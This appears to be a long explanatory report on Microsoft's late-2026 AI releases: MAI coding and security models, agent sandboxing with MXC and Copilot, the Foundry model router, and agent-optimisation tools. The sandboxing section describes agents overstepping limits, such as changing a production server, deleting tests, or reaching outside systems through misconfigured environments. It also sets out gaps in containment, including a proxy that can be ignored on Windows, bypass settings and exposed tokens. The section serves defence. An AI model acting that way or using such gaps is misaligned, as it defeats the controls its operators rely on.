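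| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

The 96% figure compares average scores, and the gap between the two models varies by benchmark. MAI Code 2 beats Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks but reaches only 75% of its score on SWE-Atlas. Aleinikov associates SWE-Atlas with complex work across a whole repository, the store of a project's code. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) lists "repo-wide reasoning" among the model's strengths, so a company that wants the model for such work should test that claim first.

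MAI Code 2 cost an average of $0.309 per task, compared with $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5, according to a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026). The MAI Code 2 figure includes a 50% promotional discount. Aleinikov puts the promotional price at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until 17 May 2027, after which both prices double.

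Once the promotion ends, the same tasks would cost about $0.618 each at full price. That is still only 10% of the cost with Opus 5.5, but 81% of the cost with GPT-6.1 Sol, so most of the saving over Sol would disappear.

The differences in cost per task don't match the differences in token price. At the promotional price, MAI Code 2's tokens cost one-eighth as much as Opus 5.5's and a quarter as much as GPT-6.1 Sol's. A task with MAI Code 2 cost one-twentieth as much as with Opus, so it must have used well under half as many tokens. It seems to have used about 1.6 times as many as Sol. These are rough estimates, because cached text has its own price.

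The reasoning effort setting may also affect the comparison. A model at maximum effort usually produces more output, which raises the bill most for an expensive model. A company that runs Opus 5.5 at a lower setting might see a smaller difference in cost and perhaps a different gap in quality.

Microsoft also had 258 people compare designs for the front end, the visible part of a website or app, without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred MAI Code 2's work to GPT-6.1 Sol's 64% of the time. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that it has not yet tuned its new coding models for fundamental science or for agents that work for a very long time.

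### MAI Code 2 Flash

MAI Code 2 Flash, the smaller coding model, competes with models that are already very cheap. Microsoft AI claims that it matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20%, again based on costs per task in Copilot's command-line tool, without subagents and with the 50% discount. On the same benchmarks as MAI Code 2 except FrontierCode, it averaged 61.0%, ahead of Luna's 55.1% and Haiku's 53.9%.

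MAI Code 2 Flash cost 5.2 cents per task, which implies about 8 cents for Luna and 26 cents for Haiku. Luna and Haiku have the same basic token prices, so the difference between them may come partly from Haiku's surcharge on long inputs and partly from how many tokens each model uses.

MAI Code 2 Flash is cheaper than Luna only because of the promotional discount. Without it, a task would cost about 10.4 cents, which is 30% more than with Luna and 40% as much as with Haiku. Microsoft's model would still have a higher score than Luna.

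The larger MAI Code 2 averaged about 67% on the three shared benchmarks, six points above the Flash version. Its cost per task, measured on its own set of four benchmarks, was about six times as high.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* includes statements from two customers that adapted the Flash model to their own work. A telecommunications company said its version outperformed GPT-6.1 Sol on standard analysis of its 5G network at one-fiftieth of the cost. A developer of automated-driving software fine-tuned the model on its past fixes for violations of a coding standard. It reported that in cases where fixes from its frontier models had needed human rework, the small model produced a fix ready to merge 44% of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost.

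The second result is more specific, but it covers only cases where the frontier models had fallen short. A fair comparison would also include how often the small model failed where the frontier models had succeeded. Both statements appear on Microsoft's product page, so Microsoft selected these examples.

Microsoft also adapted MAI Code 2 Flash for its own office software. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) reports that the resulting model, MAI Work Flash, serves Microsoft 365 products and Fabric IQ, a service that helps agents interpret business data.

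There is no known independent test of either coding model. TrustList, a software directory, searched for one and found none, and Aleinikov noted on 19 November that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had not yet listed MAI Code 2. Outside testing should become easier when the models are available on OpenRouter and other services. Microsoft has promised this but given no dates.

### MAI Cyber 2 Flash

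Microsoft's security models work inside a system code-named MDASH, in which more than 100 agents search software for exploitable bugs and propose fixes. The first, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, came out in July. According to Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, it was a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash fine-tuned for security work.

Microsoft designed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks and left the rest to a larger model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports a success rate of 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in large codebases. The score is for the whole system, with GPT-5.4 as the second model, so it doesn't show how well the small model performs alone.

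Microsoft AI claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash delivers better quality than GPT-6 Astra at less than 2% of the cost per task. The claim is based on the CyberGym-E2E benchmark, and TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) gives the scores as 92.3% and 91.5%. Microsoft sensibly left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its model's training data. On the remaining 813, the lead is six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance.

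Astra also ran with half the reasoning budget of Microsoft's model. With an equal budget, it might have done better, at a higher cost. It would be fairer to say that Microsoft's small model roughly equalled a restricted Astra at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The cost comparison uses list prices. Microsoft's model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, which is 1% of the rival's prices of $10 and $50. But customers can't buy the model at that price because Microsoft offers it only inside its own security products. That also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test.

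### Decision 1.1

The decision model is the most specialised of the seven. Programs often make small choices, such as which department should get a complaint or whether an agent's answer needs a second check. A developer can write fixed rules for these, but rules miss unusual cases. A large language model handles such cases better but may generate many reasoning tokens before it gives a one-word answer.

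Decision 1.1 chooses directly from a set of defined answers and adds a confidence score. Microsoft describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers with a score of 90% should be right. An insurer could, for example, let the model sort claims when its confidence is above 95% and send all others to an employee. If the scores are well calibrated, the insurer can estimate how many errors a given threshold will let through.

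Dotson reports that Microsoft built the model on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and that it can also analyse images. Its predecessor, Microsoft-Decision-1, came out only in October. The Google base may explain why the newer model does not always carry the MAI name, since Microsoft advertised its June models as trained from scratch.

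## October and November 2026: sandboxes for agents

Cheap models make it affordable to run an agent unsupervised for a long time, but nobody may notice a mistaken command until it has done damage. A sandbox limits that damage. On 7 October 2026, GitHub made local sandboxing, which runs on the developer's own computer, generally available in Copilot's command-line tool, the Copilot app and some VS Code sessions (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft made the underlying technology, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), generally available the same day.

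### What a sandbox has to restrict

Without a sandbox, the commands an agent runs can reach the same files, networks and credentials as the developer's own account, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. An agent that is supposed to fix a web page could also open private documents or log in to a production server. A sandbox therefore has to cover:

- files: which folders a command can read, and which it can also change
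- network: which internet addresses a command can contact, and whether it can reach other machines on the local network
- credentials: whether a command can use passwords and access tokens, and whether it can see them
- other system functions: the clipboard, the screen, simulated key presses and shutdown

In Microsoft's example, an agent updating a website has to read and change the site's code. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it should not change it. Without an outside limit, the agent may decide that changing the server is the fastest way to finish, and break the live site.

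Engineers at Microsoft assume that "the agent will eventually do the wrong thing", either because malicious text has misled it or because it has made a mistake. They argue that a prompt, such as an instruction to leave the server alone, can't guarantee behaviour, and neither can a control that the agent can inspect or influence.

### Why approving each command scales poorly

The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which the developer must accept before the program uses a tool. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, a request led to 10.8 tool calls on average. If every call needed approval, a developer who made 30 requests a day would see about 324 prompts and, at ten seconds each, spend 54 minutes on them. People who see that many prompts are likely to start approving them without reading them.

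GitHub lets developers permit some tools in advance, which reduces approval prompts. But permission to run a command doesn't limit what the command can access while it runs. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) treats approving a tool and isolating a process as two different decisions.

The developer may also be unable to judge a command from its name. A two-word package install command can download hundreds of packages and run scripts written by strangers. Agents also write new code, and Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) notes that this code can be complex and chain several operations. A developer would have to read all of it to give meaningful approval.

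### One policy, three operating systems

MXC is open-source software that connects an agent program to the operating system's isolation features. A developer or administrator writes a policy that sets which folders a command may read or change and what access it has to the network and to functions such as the clipboard. MXC translates the policy into the controls of Windows, macOS or Linux.

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces this translation through the source code of the June preview. The table combines that account with GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, which describes how Copilot restricts traffic to particular internet hosts. Copilot does this with a local proxy, a program that relays network requests and can refuse some of them.

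| System | Default method | How it limits files | How Copilot limits internet hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | ProcessContainer | Windows starts the command under a restricted identity with a list of permitted paths | Through the proxy, but a program can ignore it and connect directly |
| Linux | Bubblewrap | The command gets a separate view of the file system, where some folders are read-only and others look empty | All traffic has to go through the proxy |
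| macOS | Seatbelt | The system applies a generated list of rules that permit or deny access to each path | All traffic has to go through the proxy |

The same policy can therefore give different protection on different computers. A company whose developers use Windows can't fully rely on a list of permitted hosts. It can still block all outbound connections, since that setting doesn't depend on the proxy.

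On macOS, the proxy makes up for a gap in MXC. A developer's published notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, explain that Seatbelt cannot filter traffic by host name, so MXC rejects such rules there. Another company building an agent on MXC would have to add its own proxy.

Windows offers several isolation methods that vary in strength. Holmwood found that the June preview picked the strongest one the computer supported, and that the weakest worked by temporarily changing permissions on the user's real files. Copilot requires the strongest method, so it needs a recent, updated version of Windows 11. If the computer can't enforce a policy, the command fails instead of running without protection.

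MXC can also run code in small virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) described these as planned in June, and they were still experimental in October.

### A package install from request to result

Suppose a developer asks Copilot's command-line tool to add a chart to a web page. The sandbox is on with its default settings, and the agent needs a new package.

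1. The model returns an instruction to run `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages.
2. Copilot combines the developer's settings, its automatic permissions and any company rules into one policy. By default, the command can change files in the working folder, temporary folders and shared package caches. It can read some system and tool folders. It can use the internet but not the local network.
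3. MXC has the operating system start the command under those limits.
4. The command downloads the package and saves it in the project. Copilot returns the output to the model, which goes on to write the chart.

The developer can type `/sandbox policy npm install` to see the policy's permitted paths and network settings without running the command.

If a script in one of the packages tries to change a file in another project, the operating system blocks the change, and the command may fail. When the sandbox is the likely cause of the failure and a retry could help, Copilot can ask the developer to approve another attempt with broader access. The developer can agree, leave the command blocked or turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session. On supported Windows computers, the retry may first relax the file and process limits while keeping the network limits.

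A full bypass lifts the rule that blocked the command, but it can also expose credentials. Inside the sandbox, Copilot replaces certain credentials with placeholders. The proxy puts the real value into a request only when the request goes to an approved address over an encrypted connection, so a malicious script that copied the placeholder would gain nothing useful. Once the developer approves a full bypass, the command runs without the proxy and may have access to the real values.

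Masking also leaves credentials stored in files exposed inside the sandbox. It covers Git, GitHub's command-line program and any environment variables (named settings that programs can read) that the developer selects. By default, sandboxed commands can read package managers' configuration, including stored tokens, and can connect to the internet. A malicious install script could read such a token and send it away without breaking the sandbox's rules. GitHub chose these defaults so that ordinary installs would work. A developer can prevent this by turning off developer-tool access and permitting only the folders that a project needs, though more commands will then fail.

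### Rules that developers cannot weaken

Local sandboxing is off by default, so a company that wants it everywhere has to require it. The company can also lock individual settings so that developers can't change them, and Copilot marks these settings as "(managed)".

A command can reach an internet host only if both the company's rules and the developer's permit it, so neither set of rules can loosen the other. For example, a company might allow GitHub and its own package store, while a developer allows GitHub and the public npm registry. Commands could then reach only GitHub, and an install from the public registry would fail. If the two lists had nothing in common, Copilot would block every host.

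Even when a company requires the sandbox, a developer can turn it off for the current session if the company allows bypass requests, which Copilot does by default. GitHub said in October that companies could enforce policies "that developers cannot weaken", but this is true only if an administrator also sets `sandbox.allowBypass` to false.

Administrators can distribute Copilot's sandbox policies through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that Microsoft planned to offer Intune policies "soon" for other Windows agents that use MXC. In October, a company with several kinds of agent could not yet assume that one set of rules would cover them all.

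### The same limits for every model

The operating system checks what a command does, regardless of which model issued it. The policy therefore stays the same if Copilot's Auto feature sends one step to Claude Opus 5.5 and the next to MAI Code 2 Flash, or if a model runs on the developer's computer.

This makes it easier to use several models, because a company doesn't need separate permissions for each. It doesn't make a weaker model more accurate, so that model can still write bad code in a folder it has permission to change.

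Some of Copilot's tools get less protection than others. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, the same developer's notes on the August preview, says the built-in file tools ran inside the Copilot program, outside the operating system's sandbox. Copilot checked their requests against the policy itself, so a bug in Copilot could have let a forbidden request through. GitHub's November documentation says "most" of the commands and tools run inside the sandbox.

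### What outsiders have found out about MXC

There is no known independent security test of MXC's stable release. Holmwood's study comes closest, but it explains how the isolation works rather than testing whether an attacker can escape it.

Most usefully, it distinguishes limits that the core of the operating system enforces from limits that need a program's cooperation. File limits and the separation of virtual machines were enforced. Some network rules were not, since in June a program could ignore the proxy on both Linux and Windows. GitHub's later documentation shows that Copilot has closed this gap on Linux but not on Windows.

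Holmwood also found unfinished work in the experimental parts. One method ran the agent under a separate Windows account, and MXC gave that account access to selected folders. Access to a folder extended to everything inside it, so a careless request for a whole drive could have exposed far too much. The developers had added a filter against such requests, but in their comments they called it an emergency measure with known gaps. Another method reused the same virtual machine for several runs, so changes from one run could affect the next.

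During the preview, Microsoft warned that some of the generated policies were "overly permissive" and told users not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. According to the notes on MXC, the isolation methods did not change at the time, and MXC should be used as a guardrail against accidents but not relied on to stop a determined attacker.

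Developers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about the release. One argued that setting up three operating systems consistently is hard, and that companies shouldn't build their own sandboxes. Another read the documentation and had almost no confidence in the code. A third claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. These comments are weak evidence either way. The caution in the notes is reasonable until someone publishes a proper test.

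### Cloud sandboxes, hosted agents and finished apps

A local sandbox shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let a command escape the sandbox. Copilot's cloud sandboxes keep that risk away from the developer's computer by running the whole session in a temporary Linux environment on GitHub's service.

Copilot's cloud sandboxes use Azure's sandbox service. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, each sandbox has its own kernel, and a proxy can restrict outbound traffic and supply credentials. The Azure service is generally available, but Copilot's cloud sandboxes were still in public preview in August, and GitHub's October release covered only the local version.

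A company must turn on cloud sandboxes before its developers can use them, as GitHub's *Enabling or disabling cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise* explains. The sandboxes follow the policies that the company has already set for Copilot's cloud agent, which works on tasks on GitHub's servers (GitHub, 2026). When a developer stops a session, GitHub keeps its files and settings until the session is deleted, so the developer can resume it.

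In June, GitHub charged $0.000024 per second of computing and $0.000003 per second for each gibibyte of memory (slightly more than a gigabyte). An hour-long session with 8 gibibytes of memory would cost about 17 cents. The average request in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $1.01 in model use, so the sandbox would add little to the bill. Storing a 10-gibibyte copy of a stopped session would cost 5 cents a month.

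Foundry's hosted agents are for companies that build their own agents. Microsoft runs the agent in its cloud, and the customer can restrict the agent's outbound connections. Without restrictions, an agent that works with customer records might send them to an outside address, by mistake or because it followed instructions in a malicious document. Hosting such agents on a customer's own Azure computing clusters is in limited preview, according to Brady.

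Copilot Managed Runtime is for apps that people build with agents. An employee might ask Copilot for a tool that tracks product launches, then want to share it with colleagues. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* describes a service that hosts the finished app, handles sign-in and applies the company's rules on which data and internet addresses the app may use. Administrators get a list of all published apps. The employee can keep editing the code while colleagues use the published version.

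The runtime accepts apps from Copilot, VS Code and outside tools such as the agent Manus. It controls what the published app can access but does not confine the agent that wrote the code on a developer's laptop, so a company may need both the runtime and a local sandbox. Microsoft is previewing an option to store an app's own records in Fabric, its data platform.

| Product | What it isolates | Who sets the policy | Status | Price |
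|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot local sandbox | Most commands and tools on the developer's computer | The developer, within company rules | Generally available since 7 October | Included in Copilot |
| Copilot cloud sandbox | The whole Copilot session, on GitHub's service | Organisation and enterprise owners | Public preview as of August | By use: computing, memory and storage |
| Foundry hosted agent | A company's own agent, with limits on outbound connections | The customer | Network controls generally available since Ignite | No separate price known for the controls |
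| Copilot Managed Runtime | A published app and its access to data and internet addresses | The company's IT department | Generally available since 17 November, with a gradual rollout | No separate price known |

### Valid access and wrong settings

A sandbox does not protect systems the agent has valid access to. An agent with permission to change a project can delete its tests or add a serious bug. Evaluation carries the same risk, since rerunning an agent's tools may change real data.

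Credential masking has a similar limit. A command that holds only a placeholder can't steal the token behind it, but it can still do anything the token permits at the approved address. With Copilot's default settings, an agent can push code to GitHub without seeing the password. If the developer's account has broad rights, the agent can misuse them. To limit this, a company has to give agents narrower access rights, which is a matter for central governance.

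Files that an agent creates in a sandbox also remain after the sandbox closes. An agent might write a harmful script into the project while the sandbox blocks its effects. If the developer later runs the project in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full access. Developers therefore still need to review and test the code.

A wrong setting can undo the isolation even when the software works as designed. During tests at several AI laboratories in 2026, agents reached real outside systems through misconfigured environments.

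Copilot's settings make smaller mistakes of this kind possible. The Copilot app and the command-line tool keep separate settings, so a restriction in one has no effect in the other. Access to the local network is on by default in the app and off in the command-line tool. On Windows, a developer who wants to restrict internet hosts must turn on local network access, which may also let commands reach other machines on a private network. Changes in the app don't affect a running session until it restarts.

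The app's policy summary shows what the developer has selected, but does not confirm that the sandbox is running. In the command-line tool, `/sandbox status` shows whether the sandbox is active in the current session, and `/sandbox policy` shows the combined limits from all the settings. A team should check both before leaving an agent unsupervised.

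## November 2026: the model router after Ignite

At Ignite, Microsoft changed how the model router chooses a model. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, published on 18 November, covers the changes since August. The router remains generally available, but most of the additions are in preview.

### Auto and what it leaves out

Auto is the router without a deployment. A developer writes "auto" where a request would normally name a model, and the router picks one. Auto works in all 32 regions where the router runs, up from 28 in August. (Copilot's model picker has the same name but is a separate feature with its own routing model.)

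A customer still has to deploy the router to get:

- rate limits of its own
- a choice of routing mode
- a model subset
- processing within a data zone

To move from Auto to a deployment, the developer replaces "auto" with the deployment's name and leaves the rest of the request code alone.

Auto is convenient for a prototype, but a regulated company, such as a bank, can't use it to keep data processing inside the EU or to limit which models are used. Automatic selection is on by default in supported Foundry projects, so a developer there could start sending requests before anyone has set up a model subset.

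### A larger pool, still mostly general models

Microsoft announced at Ignite that the router now chooses from 44 models, 18 of them new since August. A few days earlier, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the router listed 43 models, with 24 from OpenAI, ten from Anthropic and nine from other developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. They range from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra down to GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model from April 2025.

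A customer without Claude deployments of its own can reach at most 33 of the 43.

The catalogue list contained no Microsoft AI (MAI) models. The announcement of 18 November lists Microsoft AI among the router's suppliers, so Microsoft had probably added at least one MAI model by then. Even so, nearly all the models in the pool are general ones, as in June.

### New interfaces and controls

Programs written for different vendors' models send their requests in different formats. The router has long accepted Chat Completions, OpenAI's older format. It now also accepts OpenAI's newer format, Responses, and Anthropic's format, Messages, both in preview. Messages works only with the Claude models that the customer has deployed, so an agent that uses it can't be routed to other models in the pool.

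These formats let the router serve agents built on other companies' software, such as LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK and the Claude Agent SDK. It also works in coding tools, including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Each needs a one-time setup that points it at a router deployment.

Per-request controls, also in preview, let developers steer the router for a single request. Previously, customers mostly relied on settings that applied to a whole deployment. One new option limits the router to models that support every parameter in the request, so developers can avoid the reasoning models that ignore the temperature setting.

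A third preview function lets the router use a customer's own model deployments first. In April, Microsoft told customers not to deploy the underlying models separately, except for Claude, because the router worked independently of their other deployments. The new option could suit a company that has reserved capacity for one model and wants to use it before paying for more.

### Filtering and ranking

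For each call, the router now works in two steps:

1. It filters the pool. It checks what the request needs, such as tools, an output format or image input, and keeps only the models that can provide it.
2. It ranks the models that are left by predicted quality and picks one according to the routing mode, as before.

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that helps staff trace late deliveries. Its router runs in balanced mode with a 2% band and can choose among four models. Model A is the strongest and most expensive, B is in the middle, C is cheap, and D is cheaper still but can't call tools. The predicted qualities below are invented.

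| Step | Models left after filtering | Predicted quality | Lowest acceptable quality | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a greeting | A, B, C | 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.951 | C |
| Plan how to find out why a delivery is late | A, B, C | 0.90, 0.84, 0.70 | 0.882 | A |
| Call a tool to look up the shipment | A, B, C | 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.931 | C |

The router excludes model D even for the greeting, because the agent sends its tool definitions with every request. Any of the other three could answer a greeting well, so the router picks C, the cheapest. For the plan, only A comes close to the best predicted quality, so the router picks A. The lookup is routine, like the greeting, so the router picks C again.

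A strict filter can be expensive. If the developer adds a parameter that only A supports and limits the router to models that support it, the router has to send the greeting to A as well.

The table also leaves out the cost of switching models. By the third step, A has the conversation in its prompt cache, but C has processed only the greeting, so moving to C means paying for it to process everything after that.

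### When a warm cache is worth keeping

Session affinity, in preview, takes the prompt cache into account. At each step of a long run, the router calculates whether staying on the same model is worthwhile. It may stay if that model's cache has probably not expired and the model's estimated quality is comparable to that of the other eligible models.

At a later stage of the wholesaler's task, each step sends 50,000 tokens of history and returns 500 tokens. The prices are again invented. The stronger model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the cheaper one costs $1 and $5. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price. The example keeps the history at a fixed length to simplify the sums.

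If the agent stays on the stronger model, each step costs $0.025 for the cached history and $0.0125 for the output, or $0.0375 in total. If it switches, the cheaper model has to process the history at full price, so the first step costs $0.05 for the history and $0.0025 for the output, or $0.0525 in total. From the second step on, the cheaper model has its own cache and each step costs $0.0075.

| Steps still to run | Stay on the stronger model | Switch to the cheaper model |
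|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0375 | $0.0525 |
| 2 | $0.0750 | $0.0600 |
| 10 | $0.3750 | $0.1200 |

Switching to the cheaper model adds 1.5 cents to the first step and saves 3 cents on each step after that, so it saves money overall if the cheaper model runs for at least two steps. Switching for only one step costs 40% more than staying, even though the cheaper model's tokens cost a fifth as much. A one-step switch would save money only if the cheaper model's prices were below about a seventh of the stronger model's.

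The right choice thus depends on how many easy steps remain, which the router can't predict with certainty. If it considered only the next step, it would compare $0.0375 with $0.0525 every time and never switch, so ten easy steps would cost $0.375 instead of $0.12. Including later steps in the calculation would avoid this, but would require a forecast of how long the easy stretch will last.

Quality can also justify a switch. If an agent on the cheaper model reaches a hard planning step, the stronger model's estimated quality should be clearly higher, and the router should switch to it despite the cost of rereading.

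Returning to an earlier model is usually cheap if its cache hasn't expired. In this example, returning to the stronger model would cost $0.2625 with an expired cache instead of $0.0375. *Prompt Caching*, from LiteLLM, whose gateway relays requests to many models, reports that with a five-minute cache lifetime, the cache was still available for 97.4% of 4,684 such returns in live traffic. At that rate, expired caches would add about 0.6 cents to the average cost of a return. An agent that waits for a person's approval between steps would probably return to an expired cache more often.

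### Comparing the router with a single model

Microsoft offers several tools for checking whether the router is worthwhile on a customer's own work. The most direct is an open-source program introduced in May (Microsoft, 2026). A team connects it to the router, a baseline model that the team would otherwise use, and a judge model that scores the answers. Microsoft says the results should show, among other things, whether the router's choices match or beat the baseline on the team's prompts, and what they cost with the router's own charge included. The program comes with mock data, so a team can view the results dashboard before connecting any models.

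The wholesaler might send 200 real requests to both the router and its usual model. Suppose the judge accepts 180 of the usual model's answers and 176 of the router's. That gap of two percentage points comes from only four answers and could easily be chance. A team would probably need well over a thousand requests to detect a loss as small as balanced mode is meant to allow. A test on 200 requests can still reveal a serious problem, such as the router regularly sending one type of request to a model that can't handle it.

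Testing prompts separately can also make the router look cheaper than it is. Without caching, a step in the earlier example costs $0.2625 on the stronger model and $0.0525 on the cheaper one, an apparent saving of 80%. In a real session where the stronger model has the history cached, switching for that one step loses money. A fair test therefore runs whole tasks and includes caching in the baseline model's cost, as LiteLLM does when it calculates savings.

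Testing whole tasks is also the only way to catch a poor model choice that causes a failure several steps later. A team should run each task more than once, because costs vary between runs.

Microsoft also links to four sample projects. The first compares the three routing modes on a user's prompts, and the second runs batches of prompts and counts how often the router picks each model. The third is a workshop that compares the router's cost and latency with those of fixed models. The fourth is an agent for on-call engineers, in which the router sends classification to a fast, cheap model and root-cause analysis to a reasoning model. Microsoft warns that the samples are for learning and aren't ready for production.

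Azure Monitor can split a router deployment's traffic by the model that handled each request. Microsoft suggests starting in balanced mode, watching this split for a few weeks and then adjusting the mode. A team that uses Auto has no deployment of its own to filter by, so it should at least record the model named in each response.

The response also includes the number of input tokens that came from a cache. In one of Microsoft's sample responses, the figure is 3,200 out of 3,254. A team could log this figure for every step to check whether session affinity keeps its caches in use.

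Published results are scarce. Microsoft's documentation charts one experiment that ran a set of prompts through each mode. Cost mode sent most of them to the smallest models, balanced mode spread them across cheap and mid-priced models, and quality mode favoured frontier and reasoning models. The modes therefore routed prompts as intended in that experiment, but the chart doesn't show whether the cheaper answers were good enough or how much money they saved. Microsoft also cautions that the distribution will vary. There is no known independent comparison of the November router with a single model.

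### Which of the August limits remain

The new filter removes one of the August limits, since developers can now exclude models that would ignore their settings. It partly removes another, because the router now checks whether a request contains an image and drops models that can't accept one. But the router's ranking still appears to rely on the text alone, and audio remains unsupported.

The context window is still a problem for long agent runs. Microsoft's catalogue lists a window of about a million tokens for the router, but that can't be the guaranteed minimum because the pool includes GPT-4o, which takes only 128,000. Microsoft's examples of what the filter checks don't include length, so a team with long sessions still needs a deployment limited to large-window models.

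The router's own charge also remains. Microsoft's April instructions for monitoring costs leave it out, so customers have to add it themselves.

Panagiotidis's objection about stable behaviour also still applies. In Microsoft's June documentation, the router sends GPT-4.1 nano a short question about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. In Microsoft's November example, the router sends a similar question to GPT-5.6 Luna, though GPT-4.1 nano was still in the pool.

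## November 2026: improving agents from their own records

An agent's answers can get worse even if nobody edits its code. The router may switch to a different model, or customers may start asking for things the instructions don't cover. Ordinary monitoring often misses the decline, because a wrong answer can arrive quickly and without an error message. At Ignite, Microsoft extended a set of Foundry tools that look for such mistakes in an agent's traces, propose corrections and test them.

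### Four steps and their release status

Brady describes the process as a loop:

1. The team defines what counts as a good answer.
2. Foundry finds a failure that keeps recurring in production, where the agent serves real users.
3. Agent Optimizer, the tool that proposes fixes, writes a candidate and tests it.
4. The team compares the candidate with the version now running and decides which to keep. That version becomes the baseline for the next round.

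In June, Microsoft had an earlier form of this loop, divided into tracing, evaluating, monitoring and optimizing (Microsoft, 2026). Agent Optimizer was then open only to customers who filled in a sign-up form, and it worked only on hosted agents, which run a customer's own code. By August it also covered prompt agents, which a customer sets up in Foundry from instructions, a model and tools, according to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026).

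The main addition at Ignite connects the second step to the third. A developer can now start from a problem Foundry has found, without first assembling test cases by hand.

| Feature | What it does | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | Finds recurring problems in traces | Generally available |
| Multi-turn evaluation | Scores whole conversations | Generally available |
| Human annotation | Lets experts judge traces and test cases | Preview |
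| Rubric evaluators | Score an agent against written criteria | Preview |
| Insights Optimization | Proposes and tests fixes for selected problems | Public preview |
| Skill Optimization | Writes reusable instructions based on traces | Preview |
| Search for cheaper configurations | Looks for a lower cost at acceptable quality | Preview |
| Programmed Training | Runs a customer's own model training | Public preview |

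Agent Optimizer is meant to improve production agents, but in August Microsoft advised against using it for production workloads. A cautious company would run it on a separate copy of the agent.

### What counts as a good answer

In *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, Marinova (2026) contrasts older machine-learning systems with generative models, which are harder to test. When a program labels product photos, each label is either right or wrong, so a team can compare the labels with a "golden" dataset of known answers. A generative model can write two good descriptions of the same product that have hardly a word in common. Agents are also difficult to test because a correct answer doesn't show that the agent followed the right steps. For example, it may correctly guess that an item is in stock without checking the inventory.

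A rubric evaluator deals with this by having a model score the agent's work against a list of criteria. For a request to cancel an order, the criteria might be that the agent checked the order's age, applied the right fee and stated the correct refund. An agent could meet these criteria with several different answers, but not with a lucky guess. Marinova recommends criteria specific to the task and wants people who know the work to refine them.

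Foundry also has built-in evaluators for live traffic. Of those Microsoft (2026) lists, one checks whether the supplied context supports a reply, another whether the agent's actions follow its instructions, and a third whether it chose the right tool. Each evaluator costs money to run because it has to process the conversation. *Evaluate More, Spend Less* (Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to reduce that cost by applying five or six evaluators together.

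### Insights Optimization step by step

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) gives the clearest account of the process. Its example is an agent that should check whether an order is eligible for a change before changing it, but sometimes makes the change first. Insights groups the conversations where this happened and describes the problem. A developer reads the description and the linked conversations, selects the issue and starts a run.

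1. **Fix the version.** Foundry pins one version of the agent, so that every candidate competes against the same configuration.
2. **Recreate the conversations.** It removes duplicates, takes a sample and turns each recorded conversation into a scenario for a simulated user, which pursues the same goal as the original customer. The agent answers afresh, using its tools.
3. **Separate the cases.** Where there is enough evidence, some failed conversations go into a training group and others into a validation group. Foundry also gathers a broader set of conversations to test general quality.
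4. **Measure the unchanged agent.** Foundry runs the current version through the scenarios and notes which failures recur.
5. **Propose a change.** The optimizer studies the training cases and the evaluators' comments, then rewrites the agent's instructions or the descriptions of its tools. Here it might spell out that the eligibility check comes first.
6. **Test the candidate.** One evaluator checks whether the selected failure has gone. A second uses a generated rubric to check whether the agent still does the rest of its job properly.
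7. **Decide.** The developer reads the proposed text and the results, and either promotes the candidate or keeps the current agent.

The two checks in step 6 can give conflicting results. An instruction to confirm eligibility before every action would stop the premature changes, but it might also make the agent confirm eligibility when a customer only wants to know a delivery date. The first evaluator would report success, while the second should flag the unnecessary work.

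Pinning the agent may not keep everything about it constant. If the agent uses the model router, Microsoft can add or retire models in the weeks between runs. Even within a run, two candidates may get answers from different models, so a team would get a cleaner comparison by naming one model for the test.

### Why the unchanged agent runs first

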